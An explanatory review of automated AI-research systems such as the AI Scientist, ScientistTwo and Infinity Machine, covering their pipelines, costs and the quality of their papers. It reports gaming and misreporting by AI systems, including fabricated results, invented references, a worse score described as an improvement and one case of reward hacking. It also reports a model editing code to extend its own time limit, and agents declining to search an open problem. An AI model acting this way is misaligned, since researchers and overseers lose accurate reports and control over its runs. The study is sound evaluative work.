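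These scores do little to separate good ideas from bad ones. The developers published a list of ideas from a grokking run, and the first 27 generated ideas all scored 8 or 9 for interest. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the model tends to overrate its own ideas.

### Running the experiments

For the experiments, version 1 uses Aider, an open-source coding assistant that edits files with the help of a language model. The cycle works like this:

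1. Aider receives the idea and the baseline results and plans up to five experiments.
2. It edits the template's program for the first one.
3. The wrapper runs the program with a fixed command and a limit of two hours. (In some runs the model edited the code to extend the limit.)
4. If the program crashes or runs out of time, Aider gets the error message and tries to fix the code, up to four times.
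5. If the program finishes, Aider gets the results, writes notes in a journal, revises the plan and goes on to the next experiment.

At the end, Aider edits the script that draws the graphs. It also describes each graph in its notes, because no part of version 1 can view images.

In the dual-scale project, Aider replaced the template's single network with two. One received each point as it was, and the other received an enlarged version. A third, smaller network set the weights of the two branches at each step *t* of the noise removal:

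output = *w*₁(*t*) × global branch + *w*₂(*t*) × local branch, where *w*₁(*t*) + *w*₂(*t*) = 1.

The paper contains these KL divergences:

| Run | Circle | Dinosaur | Line | Crescents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, one network | 0.354 | 0.989 | 0.161 | 0.090 |
| 1: two branches, equal weights | 0.369 | 0.820 | 0.172 | 0.100 |
| 2: adaptive weights | 0.347 | 0.871 | 0.155 | 0.096 |
| 3: analysis of the weights | 0.361 | 1.034 | 0.148 | 0.100 |
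| 5: deeper weight network | 0.345 | 0.862 | 0.153 | 0.093 |

The headline result is a 12.8% improvement on the dinosaur, from 0.989 to 0.862. But equal weights did better on the dinosaur than any adaptive version, although the adaptive weights were supposed to be the main innovation. Run 3, meant to study how the adaptive weights behave, scored worse than the baseline. If it trained the same network as run 2, chance alone can shift the dinosaur score by 0.16, which is more than the gain of 0.13. The final version also took twice as long to train as the baseline.

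### Writing and reviewing the paper

Aider fills in the empty paper one section at a time, from the introduction to the conclusion, using the journal and the graphs. The model then has 20 rounds of searching Semantic Scholar to write the related work section and add missing citations. Another pass removes repetition. If the document does not compile, Aider receives the error messages and has up to five rounds to correct the errors.

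An early prompt required every paper to include confidence intervals and ablations (experiments that remove one component at a time to see whether it matters). When the system had not run any ablations, the model sometimes invented a whole table of them, so the developers added an instruction to the prompts to use only real results.

The dual-scale paper came to 11 pages. Lu and colleagues checked the main results against the experiment logs and found that they matched exactly. They were also impressed that the model had reacted to weak early results by changing the weight network. But they listed a number of flaws:

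- The code enlarges each point from two numbers to four, then uses only the first two. The "local" branch therefore gets no more detail than the other one.
- On the crescents, the KL divergence rose from 0.090 to 0.093. The model described this as a 3.3% improvement.
- The model wrote that the experiments had run on V100 chips. It had no information about the hardware, which in fact consisted of H100s.
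- Some results appear under labels such as "Run 2", straight from the log, and the paper includes every intermediate experiment.
- There are only nine references.

The first flaw undermines the paper's explanation of its results. The developers suspected the network worked as a "mixture of experts", a common design in which several networks share the work and another decides how much each contributes. They compared the AI Scientist to a junior researcher who can carry out an idea competently but may not understand why it works.

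The last stage is an automated review. GPT-4o receives the text of the paper and the reviewer guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It writes five reviews, and another call merges them into one. The dual-scale paper scored 5 out of 10, with a recommendation to reject. The review included fair criticisms of the amount of computing required and the simple data. A question about the enlargement step came close to the real error. The review also included a complaint that the paper did not clearly explain its "autoencoder aggregator", a component the method does not have.

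In the original design, reviews go into the archive of ideas so that the model can consider them when it proposes the next idea, which would make the whole process a loop. In the reported runs, however, the developers generated ideas without waiting for the reviews so that they could work on many papers at once. The experiments still formed a loop, but the reviews did not influence later ideas.

### Cost and yield

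Lu and colleagues put the cost at $10 to $15 per paper, most of it for the model calls that did the coding and writing. Their results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, added up over the three templates, show where ideas dropped out:

| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Ideas, including a few examples from the developers | 154 |
| Judged novel by the model | 146 |
| Experiments completed | 83 |
| Papers completed | 83 |

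The total cost was about $750, or roughly $9 per finished paper, not counting the work of preparing the templates. Almost every idea passed the novelty check, many failed at the stage where the code had to run, and every project with completed experiments became a paper.

### Version 2: from a line to a tree

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) dropped the template. The model starts from a general theme, searches the literature while forming the idea, and writes the first program itself. It usually gets its data from Hugging Face's public collection.

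Without a template there is no working program to fall back on. Version 1 also built each experiment directly on the one before, which the developers found short-sighted. Version 2 therefore keeps many versions of the program in a tree. Each *node* consists of a script and everything that came of it: the plan, measurements, graphs, running time and any error messages. Simplified, the search works as follows:

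```
tree = first_scripts(idea)
while nodes_left(stage):
    for parent in choose(tree):              # several in parallel
        if parent.buggy:
            script = model("fix", parent)    # sees the error
        else:
            script = model("improve", parent)
        child = run(script)                  # at most one hour
        child.buggy = crashed(child) or bad_figures(child)
        tree.add(child)
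best = judge(tree)                           # root of the next stage
```

With a fixed probability, the function `choose` picks a buggy node to repair. Otherwise, a language model picks the most promising of the working nodes by comparing their measurements, the course of their training and the quality of their graphs.

`bad_figures` calls a vision model, which is a language model that also accepts images. If the model finds a missing legend or a misleading graph, the node counts as buggy even though the code ran. During the write-up, the vision model also checks that the captions match the figures and that no figure appears twice.

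A component called the experiment manager takes the work through four stages, each with its own tree:

| Stage | Purpose | Ends when | Most nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Preliminary investigation | Get a simple version working | A basic prototype runs | 21 |
| 2. Hyperparameter tuning | Adjust settings such as the learning rate | Training is stable and the code runs on at least two datasets | 12 |
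| 3. Research agenda | Carry out the main experiments | The computing budget runs out | 12 |
| 4. Ablation studies | Find out which components matter | The computing budget runs out | 12 |

After each stage, a language model selects the best node as the starting point for the next. The system also repeats the best experiments with different random numbers and calculates the average and spread of the results, which would have shown whether the dinosaur result was due to chance.

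*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026), the *Nature* paper, describes a real tree. Its experiments tested whether a network relies less on shortcuts if one slows down its learning of the features it picks up fastest. The first node built a set of handwritten digits in which colour was a misleading clue to the digit. Later nodes fixed a crash in training, added photographs of faces and birds, and balanced the combinations of colour and digit. The ablations then varied details such as the length of the warm-up period.

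A tree offers some protection against the compounding errors that stalled the 2023 loops. A bad change in version 1 carried over into every later experiment unless Aider undid it. In version 2, it spoils one branch, and the system can continue from another if it notices that the change was bad.

Ordinary code still coordinates the work. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a version of the *Nature* paper with a long supplement, describes a single "driver process" that calls the models, starts the experiments, watches for errors and timeouts, and moves the work from stage to stage. The supplement also gives a different condition for leaving stage 2. The new code has to beat the baseline on measures the language model itself defined just after it came up with the idea. In version 1, people wrote the main measures into the template.

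The AI Scientist takes from several hours to about 15 hours to produce a paper. A model now writes the whole paper in one pass, rather than section by section, and then revises it with the page limit and the vision model's comments in the prompt.

### What the tree search does not catch

One version 2 paper, "Compositional Regularization", later passed peer review at a conference workshop. It examined how well neural networks handle new combinations of familiar parts. The model proposed improving this with a training penalty on abrupt changes in the network's internal state from one symbol to the next.

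The original proposal included tests on two standard benchmarks and on machine translation, as well as a comparison with rival methods. The experiments in the finished paper use only short sums such as "3+4", with 1,000 for training and 200 for testing. The penalty did not help. The network got about 84% of the test sums right without it, and stronger penalties left the score unchanged or lowered it.

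According to the paper's text, the penalty acted on the network's hidden state, its running memory of the sum. Yamada and colleagues read the code and found that it instead applied the penalty to the representation of the input symbols. The text also describes a variant of the network as about equal to the original, but the paper's graph shows the variant at 100%.

The most serious problem was in the data. The test was supposed to use sums that the network had not seen, but when the researchers generated the data again ten times, on average about 57% of the test set overlapped with the training set. The true overlap was probably much higher. The code picks two digits from 1 to 9 and an operator at random, and the researchers' check used two operators, so there are only 9 × 9 × 2 = 162 different sums. The chance that 1,000 random draws miss a particular one is

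(161/162)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.2%.

Nearly every test sum should therefore have appeared in training. (One would expect a figure of 57% if each repeated test sum were counted only once.) The experiment tested hardly any new combinations, so it could not show whether the penalty helps with them.

The search marks a node as buggy if its script crashes or its figures look wrong, so it misses a script that tests the network on its own training data, which runs without crashing and produces figures that look normal.

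### Which jobs the system took over

| Stage | Operator's role | What does it | What people set beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea and novelty check | Choosing the question | Language model with a paper database | Theme; in version 1 also the template |
| Next experiment | Choosing the question, on a small scale | Aider's plan (version 1) or the tree search (version 2) | Number of experiments or nodes, order of stages |
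| Running the code | Executing the answer | Wrapper | Time limits |
| Checking the run | Feedback | Error messages, measurements, language models and, in version 2, a vision model | Main measures in version 1, rules for ending a stage |
| Write-up | Executing the answer; feedback, where the model interprets the results | Language model | Format and writing advice |
| Automated review | Feedback | Language model | Reviewer guidelines |

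Execution is the most fully automated of the three roles. The system gets solid feedback on whether a program ran and what it measured, but it relies on language models to judge whether the program tested the idea and whether the numbers support the conclusion. Both papers contain errors on these points.

People still set the direction, in version 1 mainly through the template, which limited the dual-scale project to four shapes on a plane. In version 2 they supplied a theme, which for the workshop was negative and unexpected results in deep learning. After the model produced about twenty ideas, Yamada and colleagues changed the prompt to get more practical ones. They then picked three ideas from the combined list of about forty to turn into papers.

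## How much human work remained in research runs described as autonomous?

The AI Scientist's developers set its topic, stages and budget before it started. Later systems also depended on people, though at different points. People can act before a run by choosing the topic, tools and budget, during it by giving advice or restarting a stalled program, and after it by checking the outputs and choosing which ones to show. In an unattended run, nobody helps during the run, but people may still help before or after it. If someone generates twenty papers in unattended runs and submits the best one, a person has still judged the results.

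### Help during the run

Schmidgall, Su and colleagues (2025) tested what a person's comments add in *Agent Laboratory*. A person gives their system a research idea, and language models in roles such as "PhD" and "Postdoc" review the literature, plan and run experiments, and write a report. In autonomous mode, the system runs every stage without pausing. In co-pilot mode, it pauses after each stage, and a person either lets it continue or makes it repeat the stage with notes, for example about a missing paper.

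The person supplies the idea in both modes, although *AgentRxiv* (2025), which builds on the system, describes autonomous mode as running the whole process without human intervention.

In autonomous mode, the system wrote 15 papers on five set questions, such as whether word order affects how language models answer multiple-choice tests. Ten PhD students reviewed them. In co-pilot mode, each participating researcher produced one paper on a topic of their own and one on a set question, and outside researchers scored the results.

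| Average score from human reviewers | Autonomous | Co-pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Overall (out of 10) | 3.8 | 4.38 |
| Quality (out of 4) | 2.0 | 2.75 |
| Soundness (out of 4) | 1.9 | 2.38 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2.3 | 2.25 |
| Contribution (out of 4) | 2.1 | 2.13 |

Papers from both modes scored well below 5.85, the average for accepted papers at NeurIPS 2024, although an automated reviewer gave the autonomous papers 6.1. The comments seem to have helped the system carry out the research better, but not to have made the research more important. The evidence is thin, however, since the co-pilot averages come in steps of 0.25, suggesting a sample of only about four researchers and eight papers.

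The co-pilots rated the quality of their experiments at 2.38 out of 5, lower than the 3.2 that reviewers had given autonomous papers from the same model. Schmidgall and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of getting the agents to carry out a researcher's exact plan.

People also gave more mundane help. Agent Laboratory often wrote a command that shut down the entire program, and someone had to remove it by hand. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) discloses three interventions in its six-day runs: a bug fix, a 24-hour extension and a request for a more readable draft.

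Min, Uzunalioglu and Trabelsi (2026), in *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems*, call this kind of work "babysitting". At Nokia Bell Labs, they had agents look for better ways to match trouble tickets from telecom networks with documents that help solve them. The agents had instructions to "never stop", but they often stopped or sat idle. The researchers eventually wrote a few lines of code that prompted the agent to continue every time it quit.

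The models also failed in different ways. Cursor's Composer 2.5 often repeated experiments it had already run. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes tried to debug the surrounding scripts instead of running experiments. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, frequently explained how to start a run with several agents when it was supposed to start one.

### Choices before the run

The telecom agents also needed what Min and colleagues call "directing". On their own, the agents adjusted standard settings such as the learning rate, so the researchers listed other things to vary, including how to represent the documents and how to select training examples. When a single agent ran the search, it mostly switched between the available options and wrote little new code.

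In three of the eight campaigns, the agents also received a description of the techniques behind the company's best system, but no agent tried any of them. The techniques were combining several models, re-ranking the search results and generating extra training data.

The best result was still good:

| System | Relevant document ranked first | Relevant document in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Single model designed by people | 20.0% | 40.0% |
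| Several models combined by people | 25.1% | 46.1% |
| Best system found by agents | 34.3% | 63.0% |
| Company's best system, designed by people | 38.0% | 78.3% |

The agents' system reached 90% of the company's best score on the first measure and 80% on the second. The project took ten weeks, compared with about ten months for the human-designed systems. A campaign with Cursor cost an estimated $150 to $200 in model charges.

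These figures overstate what the agents saved. Min and colleagues point out that the agents started with a dataset, working code, an evaluation procedure and baselines that people had already built. The estimate of $150 to $200 leaves out the work of preparing the code and instructions, and covers one of the eight campaigns.

### Checking and selection after the run

The 34.3% is also the best result from those eight campaigns. The others ranged from 20.4% to 33.8%, and the median was about 30%. A company that wants a working search system can reasonably keep the best one, but someone who runs only one campaign should expect a lower result.

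Selection is harder to see in papers. In 2025, the main conference of ACL, a leading venue for language processing research, accepted a paper written by Zochi, a system from the company Intology. According to Intology's *zochi publishes a paper*, the paper's score put it in the top 8.2% of submissions. The company presented Zochi as the first AI system to pass peer review independently at a conference of this rank.

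Intology is fairly open about what people did. Before the run, they gave Zochi a general research area. Zochi then chose a direction, devised a method, tested it and wrote the text. Afterwards, people:

- made the figures, formatted the citations and corrected small errors;
- held several rounds of internal review;
- checked all the results and code;
- wrote the rebuttal, which is the authors' reply to the reviewers, without using Zochi;
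- decided that this paper was good enough to submit.

If the account is accurate, Zochi did most of the research. The claim about peer review is weaker, because people wrote the rebuttal, which is part of peer review. The internal checks also gave them a chance to catch a serious error before any reviewer saw it.

Intology submitted only one paper and did not say in its announcement how many Zochi had written. Kirgis and colleagues warn that a developer can submit many generated papers and report only the acceptances. Choosing among papers before submission can have a similar effect. The AI Scientist's developers chose at an even earlier stage, picking the three ideas that became its workshop submissions.

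### Infinity Machine with an operator

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what the operator did. Ganesan, an independent researcher, built the system for problems where a program can check the answer. An agent works on a problem for up to about an hour, writing and running its own search programs. Code that the agents cannot change scores the result, and later attempts build on the better results. Each attempt also has a named strategy, such as "conservative" or "data structure".

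In October 2026, Ganesan used the system on fifteen problems and improved on the best known results for four catalogued open problems in quantum information. The agents found the solutions, but Ganesan, with help from an AI coding assistant, did a good deal around them:

- chose each problem and checked it against the literature;
- wrote the verifier, the starting solution and the notes for the agents;
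- launched the sessions and rated individual runs;
- added a table of what the agents had already tried to the notes after each session;
- rewrote the strategies for mathematics and machine learning;
- fixed bugs and checked the final results.

One of the four results shows how much human intervention could matter. The problem was to write a certain state of seven quantum bits as a combination of as few simple states as possible, and the best known combination used 12. In the first session, the six agents found nothing better. Two of them did not search at all, one on the grounds that this was an open research problem. Ganesan then replaced the strategies. In the next session, an agent with the new strategy "structured construction" followed a direction that Ganesan's notes listed as untried and found a combination of 10.

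### A run that started from one sentence

Ganesan later added an autonomous mode, which needs only a goal in plain English. It works like this:

1. A scouting agent picks an open problem and writes the verifier, a starting solution and some test cases with known answers.
2. Ordinary code runs the verifier on the test cases.
3. An auditing agent checks that the problem is still open and the record is current, and tries to get invalid solutions past the verifier.
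4. Other agents search for a better solution.
5. A further agent, which never sees the verifier, writes its own program to check the best solution.
6. A final agent writes the report.

The goal of the first run was to improve on the best known result for any open problem in mathematics, quantum information or theoretical computer science, provided that a program could check the result exactly. The scouting agent chose a problem about error-correcting codes, which is to find the largest set of 16-bit words that remain distinguishable when any two bits are deleted from each.

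The scouting agent gave the record as 215 words, from a 2026 paper. The auditing agent then found a code of 223 words on a public leaderboard, downloaded it and confirmed it was valid. The task failed the audit, and the scouting agent corrected the record. Without this check, a code of 216 words would have counted as a discovery, although a better one was already public.

The search began only then, starting from the 223-word code, and the agents made six attempts. None found a code with 224 words, and the last two, which both used the "conservative" strategy, returned the code they had received. The final report recorded no improvement. The run took 1 hour and 42 minutes and cost $9.86 in model charges. Ganesan did not intervene after launching it.

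### Two more runs with narrower goals

Before trying again, Ganesan gave the agents the research strategies that had helped in the earlier mathematics sessions, and named a specific table of records in each goal. To find suitable tables, Ganesan had five research agents look for records that few people were working on, and wrote goals for two of their top suggestions. The first launch failed because the two runs shared a folder by mistake, so Ganesan cancelled them, fixed the bug and started again.

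| | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Sort any 31 inputs with as few fixed comparisons as possible | Find the largest set of words with four binary and five ternary digits, any two of which differ in at least three places |
| Record | 180 comparisons | 186 words |
| Result | 180, a tie | 186, a tie |
| Nearest miss | 179 comparisons that left one input pattern unsorted | 189 words with one pair too similar |
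| Time and cost | 2 h 38 min, $7.59 | 2 h 55 min, $9.97 |

These agents searched more seriously than in the first run, but two of the six in run 2 still judged further search hopeless and returned the existing solution.

Run 2 also had a serious error that nobody would have caught in time. Fewer comparisons are better, so a solution with *v* comparisons should have scored (186 − *v*) ÷ 11. The scouting agent entered the two ends of the range in the wrong order, which made the score

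(*v* − 175) ÷ 11.

The record of 180 therefore scored 0.455, and a new record of 179 would have scored only 0.364. The system reports the solution with the highest score, so it would not have reported the new record. The test cases showed that the verifier counted comparisons correctly, but not that better solutions scored higher. The auditing agent assumed that they did, and the agent that wrote the report noticed that two scores disagreed but didn't work out why. Ganesan had made the same mistake on an earlier problem, but noticed it and cancelled the session before any agent started work.

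All of Infinity Machine's new results came from sessions with an operator, and all three autonomous runs ended in ties. This does not prove that the operator made the difference, because three runs are very few, the problems were different, and several of the problems that Ganesan chose by hand also brought no improvement. But the new quantum results are still not evidence of what the system can do from a single sentence.

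### Who filled the three roles

The table shows who did each job and, where people were involved, when they acted.

| System | Choosing the question | Executing the answer | Giving feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory, autonomous mode | Person supplies the idea before the run; models plan the experiments | Wrapper | Error messages and language models |
| Agent Laboratory, co-pilot mode | Same, but a person can change the plan during the run | Wrapper | Same, plus a person after each stage |
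| Zochi | People set the research area before the run; Zochi chooses the direction | Zochi; people make figures and small corrections afterwards | Automatic evaluation during the run; people check the work, answer reviewers and select the paper afterwards |
| Telecom agents | People set the task and search options before the run; agents choose experiments | Agents, with people helping when they get stuck | Measured search accuracy; people decide when to stop |
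| Infinity Machine with an operator | Operator picks the problem before the run and updates notes and strategies between sessions; agents choose methods | Agents | Verifier written by the operator, who also rates runs and checks results afterwards |
| Infinity Machine, autonomous mode | Operator sets a broad goal (run 1) or names a table of records (runs 2 and 3) beforehand; agent picks the problem | Agents | Verifier written by one agent and checked by code and other agents |

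## How good are the papers that unattended systems write?

The best-known test of AI-written papers was at a 2025 workshop of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops are smaller events held alongside the main conference, with lower standards for accepting papers. With the organisers' consent, Yamada and colleagues submitted three papers written by version 2 of the AI Scientist. The reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones.

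### One success out of three

People kept the most promising outputs at each stage and chose the final three papers by whether the idea fitted the workshop's theme, whether the code ran and correctly implemented the idea, and whether the formatting was right. They did not edit the papers. Yamada and colleagues argue correctly that without this filtering the system would have produced the same three papers, along with others and at a higher total cost, but a person would still have had to find the good ones.

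One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33. This was above the workshop's average threshold for acceptance and in the top 45% of submissions. The other two fell short. The organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted the successful paper, but Yamada and colleagues withdrew it. They had decided to withdraw all three whatever the outcome, so as not to set a precedent before researchers had agreed on standards for such work. They judged one paper good enough for a workshop and none good enough for the main conference.

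The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. Three typical workshop submissions would therefore yield 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 acceptances on average, and the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.3³ ≈ 97%.

One success out of three is slightly worse than average, although three typical papers would do that badly or worse about 22% of the time. The test shows that the system can produce an acceptable workshop paper, but not how often. UBC was one of the universities involved, and its computer science department's announcement, *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research*, mentions only the paper that passed.

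That paper was "Compositional Regularization", the study of short sums. Its training and test data overlapped and its penalty was misapplied, but it got past both the three reviewers and the selection, which was supposed to check that the code implemented the idea.

### An outside test of version 1

In *An Evaluation of Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tried version 1 on a topic they chose themselves, the energy use of recommender systems, which suggest films or products to users. They wrote a template that used a simple recommendation algorithm and a public dataset of film ratings, and supplied two research ideas. The system, running on GPT-4o, added ten more.

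The system judged all twelve ideas novel, including micro-batching, a well-known training technique. Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors. The other seven became papers, and four of these contained wrong or invented numbers. The median paper cited five sources, most of them old. The system also left the placeholder "Conclusions Here" in one place.

One experiment tested a method for saving energy when estimating a model's accuracy, by training and testing the model fewer times. The system was supposed to compare two, three, four and five repetitions, but it used two every time. It also failed to rerun the baseline. The paper presented the method as more accurate than the baseline, which is impossible because the method can only save energy.

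Each paper cost $6 in model charges. People, mainly an undergraduate, also spent about three and a half hours per paper writing the template, thinking of the first ideas and checking the output. Beel and colleagues compared the results to the work of a student who rushes to finish an assignment and might pass if the instructor did not look closely at the code. They tested only one topic and one dataset, with a model that is now several generations old.

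### 117 papers from 13 topics

A larger and more recent test gave the systems less to start from. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built ResearchArena, a thin wrapper around three commercial coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.6, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, and Moonshot's Kimi Code with K2.5. Each agent received a topic, such as causal learning or operating system design, and short guidelines for each stage. It had to find an idea, plan and run experiments, and write the paper, revising its own work along the way.

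The three agents each made three attempts at 13 computer science topics, for a total of 117 papers. The average run time ranged from 4 hours for Kimi Code to 13 hours for Claude Code. The experiment cost about $1,000, or roughly $9 per paper.

Zhang and colleagues evaluated every paper in three ways:

- The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automatic reviewer, read only the manuscript and scored it on ICLR's scale from 0 to 10.
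- All three agents reviewed the manuscript with access to the code, logs and results.
- Two of the researchers inspected the paper and its artifacts together. They concentrated on whether the claims matched the evidence, because they could check this objectively, unlike novelty.

They also ran the Stanford reviewer on 200 human papers submitted to ICLR 2025, half of them accepted and half rejected.

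| Papers by | Average score, manuscript only | Average score, with code and logs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 4.60 |
| Codex | 4.93 | 4.51 |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 3.38 |
| People, accepted at ICLR | 5.59 | – |
| People, rejected by ICLR | 5.34 | – |
| People, weighted by ICLR's acceptance rate | 5.42 | – |

When reviewers saw only the manuscripts, they rated Claude Code's papers about as good as the average human submission. All three agents scored lower when reviewers could also see the code and logs. The best paper averaged 6 in these reviews, which the guidelines define as marginal; acceptance starts at 8. Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers met the standard of a top venue.

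The two columns come from different reviewers, so the drop does not measure the effect of seeing the code. The reviewing agents also disagreed widely. Codex's scores averaged 2.9 and Kimi Code's 5.7, and Kimi Code rated Claude Code's papers at 6.2, higher than the Stanford reviewer did. No human papers went through the second kind of review, and their scores might have fallen too. The researchers' own inspection is better evidence.

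### Three ways to fail

Zhang and colleagues identified weak experiments as the main problem and sorted the failures into three types. In papers with *fabricated results*, the numbers or settings do not match the files, or the references are false. *Underpowered experiments* are too small to support a conclusion, such as those that use a single small dataset. A *plan/execution mismatch* means the agent left out part of the planned work, such as a comparison with a rival method.

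| Share of papers with the problem | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results or settings that do not match the files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| False references, including wrong details | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Underpowered experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Plan/execution mismatch | 18% | 21% | 33% |

In one Kimi Code project, the benchmark results were constants in the program. The code added random variation to them to produce figures for separate runs, and the paper reported these figures as measurements. Some of the analyses in the paper had no code.

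Codex fabricated far less, partly because it attempted less. It planned about 6 experiments per paper, compared with 13 for Kimi Code, and often described its papers as pilot studies. One of them tested a single image model on a single small set of pictures, which may establish very little even if the paper is honest.

Claude Code's failures were harder to spot. One of its papers, on how compilers optimise programs, claims an evaluation on 87 benchmark programs, but the files support only 20. The Stanford reviewer gave it 5.6, the average for accepted human papers. The reviewing agents could see the files and had instructions to reject papers whose numbers did not match. They still gave it an average of 5.33, and only one paper in the study scored higher.

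When Codex used more powerful chips to repeat the eight topics that need graphics processors, its average score from the reviewing agents fell from 4.50 to 4.26.

### What a near-human score is worth

The Stanford reviewer barely separates good papers from bad ones. Its average scores for accepted and rejected ICLR papers differ by only 0.25 points, compared with 1.52 points for human reviewers. (The human gap is partly built in, because conferences base their decisions on those scores.) The automatic scores have standard deviations of 0.59 for accepted papers and 0.75 for rejected ones. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the chance that a random accepted paper outscores a random rejected one is

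Φ(0.25 ÷ √(0.59² + 0.75²)) ≈ 60%,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Tossing a coin would give 50%. An average of 5.45 for Claude Code, next to 5.42 for people, is therefore weak evidence that the papers are equally good.

The reviewer's written recommendations are less favourable to the agents than its scores. Zhang and colleagues read every review and classed it as "accept" or "reject". The reviewer favoured accepting 76% of the papers that ICLR had accepted and 52% of those it had rejected, but only 41% of Claude Code's papers, 13% of Codex's and 5% of Kimi Code's.

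Zhang and colleagues used the same reviewer to compare their agents with FARS, a much more expensive system from the company Analemma. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system wrote 166 papers on 67 AI topics in its first public run. Zhang and colleagues scored 102 of these papers. The average score was 5.06, between the averages for Codex and Claude Code, and the reviewer favoured accepting 22% of the papers. Only one FARS paper scored 6 or more, compared with 8 of Claude Code's 39.

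FARS reportedly cost $104,000, or about $1,040 per paper, more than a hundred times as much as ResearchArena, but its papers did not score higher. The extra spending may have made its experiments sounder, but a reviewer that sees only the manuscript would be unlikely to notice, and the comparison did not cover FARS's code and logs.

### Starting from a published paper

In September 2026, Nam, Yoon and colleagues at Google reported much stronger results in *ScientistTwo*. They describe a system that beat the published human result on 86 of 107 research problems, without human intervention during the runs.

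Each "problem" was an accepted paper together with its code. Of the 107 papers, 38 came from NeurIPS 2025 and 5 from ICLR 2026. The other 64 came from ICML 2026, another leading conference, which had singled them out for special attention as "spotlights". The team used only papers that passed a filter for reproducibility and similar requirements. So before ScientistTwo started, people had already found a question worth a conference paper, invented a method that worked, and chosen the datasets and measures. The templates in version 1 of the AI Scientist served the same purpose, but these papers and their code were far more advanced starting points.

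ScientistTwo then works as follows:

1. It lists the weaknesses of the published method and proposes ideas for fixing them, ranked by novelty.
2. It reproduces the main experiments on a small part of the benchmark.
3. It tests two ideas per round on that part, for up to four rounds, and moves promising ones to the full benchmark.
4. It picks the best idea and removes its components one at a time to find out where the gain comes from.
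5. It writes a paper, obtains an automatic review, runs extra experiments to answer the criticism and revises the text, up to twice.

If a final check finds the paper too weak, the system can revise the idea once more. On the NeurIPS problems, this took two and a half days and cost $3,765 per paper on average.

One of the resulting papers improves a forecasting method that looks up similar stretches of past data. ScientistTwo split the retrieved stretches into slow trends and fast fluctuations, and trained a small network to weight each. It also added a switch that turns retrieval off when it doesn't help. The average squared error over seven datasets fell 2.5%, from 0.1940 to 0.1892, and results improved on six of the seven.

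The average gain over all 86 successes was 25.2%, but the median was 7.7%, so a few very large improvements account for much of the average. Some of the smaller gains may be luck, because the system tries up to eight ideas and picks the winner by its results on the full benchmark. But it does not count every higher score as a success. In one ICLR project, it rejected a new variant that beat the published method on five of six measures, because the gain came from general training tricks and not from the new idea.

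### Who graded ScientistTwo

Nam and colleagues ran two automatic reviewers, the Stanford reviewer and Google's ScholarPeer, on both ScientistTwo's papers and the human-written papers it had started from.

| Papers | Stanford reviewer | ScholarPeer |
|---|---|---|
| ScientistTwo (86) | 5.7 | 7.5 |
| NeurIPS 2025, accepted (38) | 5.5 | 6.2 |
| ICLR 2026, accepted (5) | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| ICML 2026, spotlights (64) | 6.1 | 6.9 |

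ScholarPeer also supplies the reviews inside the loop, so its high score partly reflects how well the system learned to meet ScholarPeer's criteria. On the 49 papers that grew out of ICML spotlights, a second round of revision raised ScholarPeer's acceptance rate from 79.6% to 93.9%, while the Stanford reviewer's fell from 73.5% to 69.4%. The Stanford reviewer had no role in the loop, but the system's 0.2-point lead over NeurIPS papers means little because the same reviewer's scores for accepted and rejected ICLR papers differed by only 0.25 points.

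Nine experienced reviewers also compared 33 of ScientistTwo's papers with accepted papers by humans, on a scale where 3 means equal and higher numbers favour ScientistTwo. ScientistTwo scored 3.0 overall, 3.5 on the choice of benchmarks and rival methods, and 2.9 on the soundness of the method. This is the best evidence that the papers are good, though the developers organised the comparison. They concede that the system does not yet consistently reach the level of spotlight papers.

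The papers also passed an integrity audit, which Meng and Pfister (2026), in *Science One Framework*, had introduced for an earlier Google system. Both are also among ScientistTwo's authors. The audit has four parts:

- rerunning the code to see whether it gives the reported scores;
- inspecting the code for reward hacking and other violations of the task's rules;
- looking up every reference;
- comparing the description of the method with the code.

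Meng and Pfister checked 75 papers from five systems and found that one system had invented 21% of its references. ScientistTwo's published audit covers the 49 papers based on ICML spotlights. All the scores were reproducible, all 1,814 references were real, and every description matched its code.

ScientistTwo runs similar checks itself and repairs or discards what fails. In papers written without these steps, the audit found 19 false references and one case of reward hacking, and only 39 of 50 descriptions matched the code. The repairs make the papers describe the work more accurately, which is an improvement on Kimi Code's invented measurements. But the audit cannot show whether an experiment was a fair test of its question. For example, a rerun of the AI Scientist's experiment on sums could reproduce the original scores with the test sums still in the training data.

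### Why both results can hold

ResearchArena and ScientistTwo set their systems very different tasks.

| | ResearchArena | ScientistTwo |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Topic and short guidelines | Accepted paper with working code |
| Main models | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Kimi K2.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash |
| Cost per paper | About $9 | About $3,765 |
| Papers in the results | All 117 | 86 successes out of 107 attempts |
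| Average from the Stanford reviewer | 4.24 to 5.45 | 5.7 |

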